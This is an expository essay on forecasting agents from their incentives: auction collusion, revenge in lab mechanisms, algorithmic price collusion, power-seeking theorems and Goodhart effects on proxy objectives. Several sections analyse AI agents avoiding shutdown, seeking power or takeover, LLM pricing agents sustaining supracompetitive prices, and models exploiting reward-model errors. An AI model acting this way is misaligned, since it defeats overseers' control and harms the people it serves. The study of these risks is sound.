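Unlike a bidder for a single object, a firm that wants several licences has a reason to hold back. Suppose two identical licences are for sale, each worth 90 to firm A and 80 to firm B. If both firms try to win both licences, the price of each rises to 80, and A wins both, gaining 20. If each firm settles for one licence while the price is still near zero, A gains about 90 and B about 80. Economists call this demand reduction. Cramton and Schwartz describe a version where neither firm knows the other's value. Under fairly mild assumptions about the firms' beliefs, each firm still drops to one licence immediately, and the seller gets nothing.

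Firms don't need to discuss who gets which of two identical licences, but they do when there are 1,479 different ones. The FCC's designers had treated a bid as an offer to buy, but their rules made bids visible to every rival, so firms could also use them to communicate about who would get which licence.

In Germany's 1999 spectrum auction, Mannesmann used its opening bids to suggest a split with T-Mobile, its only serious rival. The government was selling ten blocks, and any new bid on a block had to be at least 10% above the last one. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20, so T-Mobile could see that Mannesmann was inviting it to take the first five blocks at 20 million and leave Mannesmann the others at the same price. T-Mobile did so, and the auction ended after two rounds.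 According to the economist Paul Klemperer, a T-Mobile manager denied any agreement but called the opening bid a clear offer.

T-Mobile had good reason to accept the offer. Suppose each block is one megahertz, worth 30 million marks to Mannesmann and 28 million to T-Mobile. If they fight for all ten, the price rises to 28 million per block, Mannesmann gains 20 million in total and T-Mobile gains nothing. If they take five each at 20 million per block, Mannesmann gains 50 million and T-Mobile 40 million. If T-Mobile then bid for a sixth block, Mannesmann could raise the price of T-Mobile's other five. Auctioneers set a minimum raise to keep the bidding moving, but here T-Mobile could also use it to work out what price Mannesmann had in mind.

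### Taking away the signals

The FCC's first fix was click-box bidding, in which firms choose from a short list of fixed raises instead of typing an amount. This stopped firms from choosing the last digits of their bids but, as Cramton and Schwartz point out, it did not stop retaliation, because NorthCoast's bid for Harrisburg would have meant the same thing at any price.

The FCC later stopped publishing bidders' names while an auction was running, as in its 2008 sale of the 700 MHz band. Without names, a firm can't tell which rival to punish for contesting its market. But hiding names also hides useful information, such as whether a well-informed rival thinks a licence is valuable. Hiding names would have achieved little in Germany, where each of the two serious bidders could guess who had made the other bids. More bidders would have helped there, since two firms can't quietly divide a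 market if a third wants part of it.

### A fine that invited revenge

The designers of the spectrum auctions were right about what bidders wanted, but in a laboratory test of sequential mechanisms like Moore and Repullo's, the designers' theory was wrong even about what participants wanted. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report that large fines for lying led people to retaliate against those who had rightly accused them.

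The main experiment, which Fehr, Powell and Wilkening first described in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), paired students as buyers and sellers. The seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. Both could see the good's value, but the price depended on the value the buyer reported.

1. The buyer announces a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. The price is 70 plus three quarters of the amount by which the announcement exceeds 100.
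2. The seller can accept that price or challenge the announcement. A challenged buyer immediately pays a fine of 250.
3. The challenged buyer can then buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives this price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller is fined 250 too.

Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer says 240. After a challenge, the buyer can purchase it for 245 and gain 15, or refuse and gain nothing. The buyer loses the fine either way, so a buyer who cares only about money accepts, and the seller gets 495 by challenging and 175 by not challenging. The theory therefore predicts that the threat of a challenge always keeps buyers honest, that sellers always make the better good and that nobody issues a challenge. Each pair would earn 140 in total, compared with a predicted 90 without the mechanism.

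Over the first ten periods, pairs earned an average of 7. Sellers made the better good only 57% of the time. Buyers reported the good's value truthfully in 38% of cases when it was worth 260 and 30% when it was worth 120. Most of the others understated it slightly. Sellers challenged fewer than 30% of these small lies. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused the offer in 56 of 64 cases.

In the example, a buyer who refuses gives up 15 but makes the seller lose 250 instead of receiving 495, a difference of 745. According to the article's *Online Appendix* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), a buyer will refuse if they are willing to pay about two cents to take a dollar from the seller. A seller who expects a refusal would lose 425 by challenging the lie, and so usually lets it pass.

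The participants predicted each other well. When the good was worth 260, 82% of buyers thought sellers would be unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240, or would never do so. Among sellers who faced a small lie about a good of that value, 72% thought the buyer would probably or certainly refuse after a challenge. The participants reasoned backwards from the last stage, as the theory assumes, but they expected the buyer to act differently there than the theory predicts.

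Confusion was part of the problem. In another version, the experimenters explained both sides' incentives and had participants practise against a computer that played the predicted strategy. Small lies about the better good fell from 54% to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of them. But buyers still refused about half the offers that followed a justified challenge of a lie about the better good, and pairs averaged only 54.5. Random mistakes can't explain the original results either, since a buyer choosing by coin toss would have refused only half the time.

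Fehr and colleagues also let pairs in the main experiment opt out of the mechanism for the last ten periods. At least one partner, usually the buyer, did so 65% of the time. Pairs without the mechanism averaged 94, compared with 56 for pairs that kept it.

A smaller fine, which seemed an obvious remedy, unexpectedly led many buyers to lie. With the fine at 80 and slightly lower prices, 41% of buyers who had received the better good announced the lowest possible value, 100. They expected a challenge, after which they could accept the offer and be sure to gain 260 − 105 − 80 = 75. Telling the truth would bring 90 if the seller accepted it, but a loss of 80 if the seller challenged it and the buyer refused the offer. Many of these buyers feared an unjustified challenge and preferred to lie and pay the fine.

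The most successful redesign made use of the desire for revenge. The buyer and seller announce the value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller pays a fine before deciding whether to challenge. A seller whose buyer has lied is then angry and risks no further fine by challenging. In the second set of ten periods, sellers made the better good in 366 of 400 cases, and more than 90% of announcements about it were truthful. Fehr and colleagues prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium for a wider range of vengeful people under the new rules than under the old ones. But they also show that the new rules, unlike the old ones, can have an equilibrium in which both sides report the same false value.

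### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Competition law in most countries forbids firms from agreeing on prices. It mostly allows a firm to set a high price independently, partly because economists thought rivals would struggle to keep prices high without talking to each other. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple computer programs kept prices high without communicating.

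Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the best record but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates the table each time. The programs were given no information about the market, could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. They typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

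When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. This response resembles the threat that could keep prices high at the two petrol stations. Prices were also closer to the competitive level when the programs put less weight on future profits.

Several economists doubt that this tells us much about real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and each learned against a copy of itself. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices in such simulations can arise without any real threat of retaliation, because the programs stop experimenting too early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level if the programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged. The price also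 depends on how the programs learn, so a designer who knows only that two programs maximise profit can't predict it.

The objection about speed does not apply to language models. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market and told it to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of these agents soon charged well above the competitive price, and some of their written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. Small changes to the instructions that seemed harmless also changed the prices considerably. For example, agents charged less when told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

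Some evidence comes from real petrol stations in Germany, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied those that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, starting about a year later. The researchers had to infer from sudden changes in pricing patterns which stations used the software, so they could not check what any program had learned.

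### An auction that adjusted to its own mistakes

In 2016 and 2017, the FCC bought broadcasting frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. It offered each station a price that fell from round to round, and the owner could leave at any time and keep broadcasting. For the owner of a single station, this worked like the rising auction in Li's experiments, but with a falling price. It was just as obvious that the best strategy was to leave only when the price fell to what the frequency was worth to them.

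The FCC's auction rules let it find out how much spectrum it could profitably move from TV stations to phone companies without having to predict the amount. It first tried to clear 126 MHz, for which the stations wanted $86.4 billion and the phone companies offered about $23 billion. The rules then required it to try again with a smaller target. On the fourth attempt, the stations accepted $10.05 billion for 84 MHz, and the phone companies paid $19.8 billion for the part that was resold. The first target was far too high, but this only delayed the sale.

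Owners of several stations still had a reason to keep some out of the auction, which is the sellers' version of demand reduction. Suppose a firm owns two stations worth 10 each to it. If it offers both, the price might settle at 12 each, for a total gain of 4. If it withholds one, the FCC has fewer stations to choose from and the price might settle at 20, for a gain of 10. Investment firms had bought groups of stations before the auction, and Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues calculated that withholding some of them could raise the FCC's costs significantly.

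### Which failures the incentives would have revealed

A forecaster who knew only what the spectrum bidders wanted could have predicted that they would try to share the licences, because the gains from sharing are easy to calculate. Predicting that USWest would write "378" at the end of a bid would have been much harder. To see the risk, the designers only needed to notice that firms had a reason to communicate and that the rules let them do it in public.

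Predicting from monetary incentives gave the wrong forecast for Fehr's buyers, and more reasoning about money would not have corrected it. But a designer could have checked how little a player had to pay to hurt another. A player could pay 15 to inflict a loss of 745, which would have been a warning even to someone who didn't know how vengeful the students were. The pricing programs' incentives are compatible with both high and low prices, so the designer has to test the particular programs or change the market to make high prices harder to sustain.

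## Which means will an agent choose if its final aims are unknown?

A forecaster who knows little about an agent's objective may still have some idea of what the agent will do. A stranger who wins the lottery might want to sail round the world, open a bakery or pay for a new church roof, but will probably cash the ticket first. Cashing the ticket is an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps the agent reach other goals.

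Omohundro applied this idea to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro expected such systems to try to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The paper also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their objectives.

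Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a forecaster who knows only that an agent is intelligent knows little about what it wants. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. The ones he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

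### Useful means and likely means

The convergence thesis claims that certain means would help with most goals, and that capable agents will therefore pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that most agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law.

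Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects the drawbacks to be small is already assuming something about its desires. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to gather resources. This is a good answer to the claim that every agent would gather them. But delay is a drawback for many other goals too, and a more capable agent would usually need less time to gather the same resources.

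### A fork in the road

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the second claim mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between states of the world, and the agent's objective gives each state a score, called a reward. The agent always does what best serves its objective, which the forecaster doesn't know.

Suppose a traveller looking for somewhere to settle reaches a fork and can't turn back after choosing a road. The west road leads only to Ashby. The east road leads to a junction with roads to Burley and Corby. The forecaster doesn't know what the traveller likes, so treats the traveller's scores for the three towns as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each town is then equally likely to be the traveller's favourite. The east road gives access to two of the three, so a traveller who cares only about where they end up goes east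 two times in three.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over all the objectives the agent might have, of the best value it can attain from there. In Ashby this is the average of one random score, or 1/2. At the junction it is the average of the higher of two random scores, or 2/3. The full definition also allows for impatience:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

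Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

The east road is the better forecast in this example simply because more of the places that could be the traveller's favourite lie along it. The traveller doesn't want power and may never think about it.

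### Swapping the scores

The forecaster can get this result without random scores by taking any three different scores, such as 10, 5 and 0, and listing every way of assigning them to the towns.

| Ashby | Burley | Corby | Best road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | West |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | West |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | East |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | East |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | East |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | East |

In any row where Ashby is best, swapping Ashby's score with Burley's makes Burley best, and swapping it with Corby's makes Corby best. Each western row therefore produces two eastern rows. No two western rows produce the same eastern row, so at least twice as many rows favour the east as the west.

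Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose an agent's options after one move include a copy of all its options after another, once the states are relabelled. Then for any objective, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first move as favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that if the first move offers *n* such copies, at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour it as favour the second.

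The two moves must also lead to separate places. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a position from which the agent can reach any of three end states, which gives that position a power of 3/4. The other move leads to a position from which the agent can reach only two of those three, which gives it a power of 2/3. The move to the more powerful position is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour on the way to the two end states that both positions can reach.

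An agent's choice also depends on how patient it is. A traveller who cares only about the next stop compares Ashby with the junction, and is equally likely to prefer either. The results about where agents end up apply to agents that care about their long-run average reward. They also assume a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Chance events can easily break the exact match between one set of options and another.

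The best-known application is to shutdown, which models of AI agents often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are 999 other states in which the agent could stay for good, and all 1,000 are equally likely to be best, it will avoid shutdown 999 times in 1,000. It is just as unlikely to stay for good in a particular corner of a room. But to end up anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown completely, while it can still pass through the corner.

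Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models resources directly, in a universe divided into regions. An agent in this model loses nothing by stripping resources from a region it doesn't care about, and it will do so if they are worth more to it elsewhere. How worrying this result is depends on how plausible it is that an agent would be completely indifferent to some regions.

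### Agents that fall short of the best choice

Real agents rarely find the best option, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the swapping argument doesn't require optimal choice. The agent only has to be retargetable, which means that whenever its settings lead it to one group of outcomes, some swap among those settings would lead it to the other group. A traveller who always chooses the worst town is retargetable and also goes east two times in three. So does a traveller who chooses a town at random, though one who chooses a road at random goes east only half the time. A mule that always turns west isn't retargetable, so their result doesn't apply to it.

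Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning program, never got out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could have made it fetch something from another room. Changing the rewards can send a program that explores well almost anywhere. Far more possible screens are outside the first room than inside it, so most rewards based on the final screen would lead such a program to leave.

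Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value methods they can point at many different tasks. If so, the forecast that an agent will keep its options open gets stronger as agents become more capable. DQN, a less capable method, would have stayed in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge whatever it was rewarded for.

But the forecaster has to know whether the objective scores actions or outcomes, because the same counting argument can give opposite forecasts for the two. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If objectives score the first action itself, four in five favour something other than down, but if they score where the player ends up, most favour going down.

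### Desires drawn at random

Gallow allows the agent to care about anything, including the means it uses to get what it wants. An agent that could calculate more digits of π by taking over a power station might still prefer not to interrupt its calculations to do so. Gallow imagines drawing the agent's desires at random, so that the agent is no more likely to favor one possible world than another, and asks what a perfectly rational agent with those desires would do.

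An agent with random desires that makes a single choice between two options is equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. This is true even if the choice is whether to gather resources, as long as the agent makes no further choices. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

The first bias is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose a traveller can go to Ashby, go to Burley, or let a coin toss decide between Corby and Derby. If the traveller's liking for each town follows the same bell curve, the chances of choosing each option are about 35% for Ashby, 35% for Burley and 30% for the coin toss. The traveller chooses the best option, and the coin toss is less likely to be best because its value is the average of two towns' values, which is less often extremely high or low. The effect is limited, since Gallow proves that with three options, none can have less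 than a 25% chance of being chosen.

The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between tea and coffee, and can first take a pill that would make it choose coffee. It may care about the pill as well as the drink, so the possible results are coffee with the pill, coffee without it and tea without it. The agent can get either of the last two by refusing the pill. If all three are equally likely to be its favourite, it refuses two times in three, for the same reason that the traveller goes east.

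Gallow describes one exception, an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press only the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want to press only the left one. The agent can therefore keep its present desire only if it never presses the left button.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If every prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will pass up the first one.

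These biases can conflict with one another and with survival. Gallow describes a game in which an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the game has at most nine rounds, there are ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger because the safe option leads to no further choices. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans would therefore probably risk its life. The bias against leaving things to chance favors the safe option.

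Gallow concludes that keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and finds no general bias towards survival, resources or a better mind. An agent that improves its mind may even leave more to chance, since it can't know what it will choose afterwards. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

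### When nobody can say which option gives more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the thesis. It models an agent's position as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown aims is more likely than not to choose the first.

Sometimes the extra lotteries extend the smaller set in every direction, so that for any lottery in the smaller set and any outcome, the larger set contains a lottery that makes that outcome a little more probable. Every agent will then choose the larger set, unless it is indifferent among all outcomes. A forecaster can predict this without knowing the agent's aims, just as one can predict a dominant strategy without knowing the agent's beliefs.

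Tarsney thinks survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the outcome it would have got if destroyed. Free information meets it too. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and neither condition applies to those.

Suppose a traveller must go to one of four towns and can buy one of two tickets. With the veto ticket, the traveller rules out one town and goes to one of the other three at random. With the favourite ticket, the traveller names one town and goes there with probability 1/2, and to each of the others with probability 1/6. The table gives the average value of each ticket to two kinds of traveller, counting a good town as 1 and a bad one as 0.

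| | Veto ticket | Favourite ticket |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes three of the towns** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Likes one of the towns** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A traveller who is easy to please wants protection from the one bad town, while a picky one wants a better chance of the one good town. Turner and colleagues' measure doesn't settle which ticket the traveller will choose either. If the four towns have independent random scores between 0 and 1, both tickets have an average value of 0.6, and the traveller is equally likely to choose either. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can always identify the more likely choice. To predict the choice, a forecaster has to know something about how the agent's aims came about.

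This problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any objective, and being close to it is nearly as good. How much risk the agent will take to get there still depends on its aims. Suppose its best possible outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If it can expect 0.6 by leaving things alone, and a failed attempt would bring its worst outcome, it will try for absolute power when the chance of success is above 60%. An agent that can already expect 0.95 will try only if the chance is above 95%.

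Tarsney therefore expects the forecast to be much less useful in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking more power often means giving up a great deal. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, all of them have absolute power over the toppings.

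### The step to catastrophe

Bostrom and others have used instrumental convergence to argue that advanced AI could permanently take control from humanity. Thorstad points out that this argument needs a far stronger claim than either of the two in Bostrom's thesis. Agents with many different goals would have to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given good grounds for this stronger claim, either informally or with a theorem.

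The informal case is that designers will give AI systems the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad accepts that small mistakes are likely but doubts that they will be large enough, because language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since a system can understand an objection without caring about it. Tests of how AI agents behave are more informative.

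One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over. An agent could want to keep running so that it can save whales.

Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states. The agent can never leave this network and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most objectives favour going in. If that forecast is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because the states in the network are so alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown either.

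There are two good replies. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem can leave out implausible objectives, such as one that values the 400th sheep a thousand times more than the 401st. This avoids the absurd forecast, but the forecaster must now say which objectives are plausible, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary. Tarsney's argument avoids the problem because it doesn't count states. An agent that stays out of Dreamland but can enter later at no loss keeps every option Dreamland offers, however many sheep are there.

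Thorstad's last objection is the most serious. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't mean the person was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more swaps that favour crime, but the forecaster still learns almost nothing about what this person will do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) made the related point that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, whereas a forecaster wants to know which objectives are likely given the choices designers will make.

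Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They say that designers usually try to specify a good objective, so the forecaster isn't ignorant, but that it may be hard to find objectives that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, and that if the tendency is there by default, designers may find it hard to be sure before release that they have removed it. Thorstad wants a positive argument for catastrophe before governments act on the fear of it, while Tarsney asks how confidently anyone can rule catastrophe out. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about how reliably training produces the intended aims.

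### Weighting the objectives

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose designers built the traveller to settle in Ashby, and the forecaster is 90% sure that they succeeded. If they failed, the forecaster knows nothing about what the traveller wants. The chance that the traveller goes east is then 10% × 2/3, or about 7%. If the east road led to 999 towns instead of two, the chance would rise to just under 10%. Adding more towns could never raise it above 10%, because the number of towns affects the forecast only in the case where the designers failed.

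The intended objective may itself require the means in question. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot whose owners want it to avoid being deactivated. A forecaster who knows the robot's job can predict from that, without counting objectives, that it will try to avoid deactivation.

The 10% also needs a closer look, because designers who make a mistake seldom end up with an objective drawn at random. They are more likely to get one that resembles what they wanted, such as a measure that usually rises when things go well. Two-thirds is then the wrong number to use, and the forecaster has to work out which means would appeal to an agent with that particular mistaken objective.

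## What happens as an imperfect objective is pursued more competently?

A school that wants educated children may reward test scores, and a website owner who wants satisfied readers may count clicks. Test scores and clicks are proxy objectives, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. An agent that gets better at raising the proxy often produces more of what the designer wants too, at least for a while.

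### Rewarding the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The school values the week at √(*b* × *c*), where *b* is the hours spent on tested skills and *c* the hours spent on everything else. If the school asks for an even split, it gets √(20 × 20) = 20. If it then adds a bonus for tested skills, the teacher works 50 hours but spends all of them on tested skills, because only those hours earn the bonus. The week is now worth √(50 × 0) = 0.

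Even the smallest bonus would have this effect, so the school does best with a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version for a homeowner and a builder. If a job is worthless without some attention to qualities nobody can measure, and the builder can move attention freely between tasks, no payment proportional to the measured result beats a fixed fee. The landowner who gave the farmer a share of the crop avoided this problem only because nothing but the crop mattered.

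In milder cases, an extra hour on tested skills displaces only part of an hour of other teaching. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an hour of tested work is

value of a tested hour − (hours displaced × value of an untested hour).

Suppose a tested hour is worth 3 to the school and an untested hour is worth 4. If each tested hour displaces a quarter of an hour of other teaching, the best bonus for test scores is 2. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero, and if it displaces more, the school should cut pay when scores rise. But if teaching the tested material makes the rest easier to teach, the bonus should be more than 3.

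The damage done by a bonus for test scores depends on how well the teacher responds to it. A teacher who had no idea how to raise scores would go on teaching as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who raised scores by giving the class the answers. They suggest splitting such jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI systems.

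### Choosing by a flawed score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can fail in this way just because someone uses it to choose between options, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it.

Suppose an employer hires by a test on which each candidate's score is their ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since they have the same distribution, each contributes half of a score on average. People who score *u* therefore have an average ability of *u*/2, so those who score 4 have an average ability of 2. High scorers are less able on average than their scores suggest, but the employer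 still gets abler people on average by requiring higher scores.

The result is very different if luck follows a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but makes extreme values much more likely.

| Score | Average ability if luck is normal | Average ability if luck is Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

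If errors are normally distributed, a score of 100 most likely combines 50 points of ability with 50 points of error, because one value of 100 is far less likely than two of 50. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, an error of 100 is rare but still vastly more likely than an ability of even 10, so a candidate who scores 100 almost certainly has ordinary ability and a very large error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the same pattern, in which a little selection helps but a lot achieves nothing.

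Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give general conditions for both results, assuming that error and true value are independent:

- If the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as the required score rises.
- If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, average true value returns to what a random choice would give.

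A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the measure is wildly wrong. Its typical accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the two kinds of luck in the table have similar effects on ordinary scores.

### Errors that depend on what is chosen

As long as error and true value are independent, choosing a high score is never worse on average than choosing at random. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this independence is implausible. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world with far more mannequins than people. An agent that searches widely enough for smiles will reach situations where smiles no longer indicate happiness.

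Kwa and colleagues show that dependence between error and ability can matter even when large errors are very rare and the errors average zero at every level of ability. In their example, the test is exact for people whose ability is below −1 or above 1, but noisy for everyone in between. Very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so however high the employer sets the bar, the average ability of those who pass never rises above 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) has an example in which true value falls towards zero as the proxy rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

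Language models provide some evidence about which kind of error occurs in practice. Developers often train them to score highly on a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgements to score answers, and penalise them for moving too far from their original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty doesn't guarantee that the language model won't exploit them. It could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous score, which would greatly raise its average score while barely changing its overall behaviour.

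The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails. Yet in 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that optimising too much did harm. They used one reward model as the true standard and trained others to imitate it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the original model, then declined. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors were not independent of quality.

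Not every flawed proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure that is always 10 too high still ranks everything correctly, so optimising it does no harm. It also reports that Khalaf and colleagues found conditions that lead to several other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

An error in a measure does little harm if it is small for every option the agent has. Suppose the measure is never wrong by more than 5 points. The agent picks the option with the highest score. That option's true value may be 5 below its score, and the best option may score 5 below its true value, so the designer loses at most 10 points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this bound, with the warning that a small error on tested cases does not guarantee it. A more capable agent has more options, and the extra ones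 are usually untested.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that include some of the things a designer values but omit others. In its example, a website designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.

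Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and no score can fall below zero. The designer can measure only revenue and engagement and tells a program to maximise their sum.

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| **Best point** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
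| **Later** | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| **End** | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer would be better off with a mediocre program that got stuck at the second row than with one that finished. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

The final loss is small here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof also assumes that the designer always prefers more of each attribute and that increasing any attribute uses resources.

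1. Pick any level of true value, such as 0. Among the feasible states worth at least 0, one has the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, reduce the omitted attribute a little and use the resources this frees to increase a measured one. The proxy score rises.
3. The new state has a higher score than any feasible state worth at least 0, so its own true value must be below 0. An agent that fully optimises the proxy will reach a score at least as high, and so ends up below 0 too.

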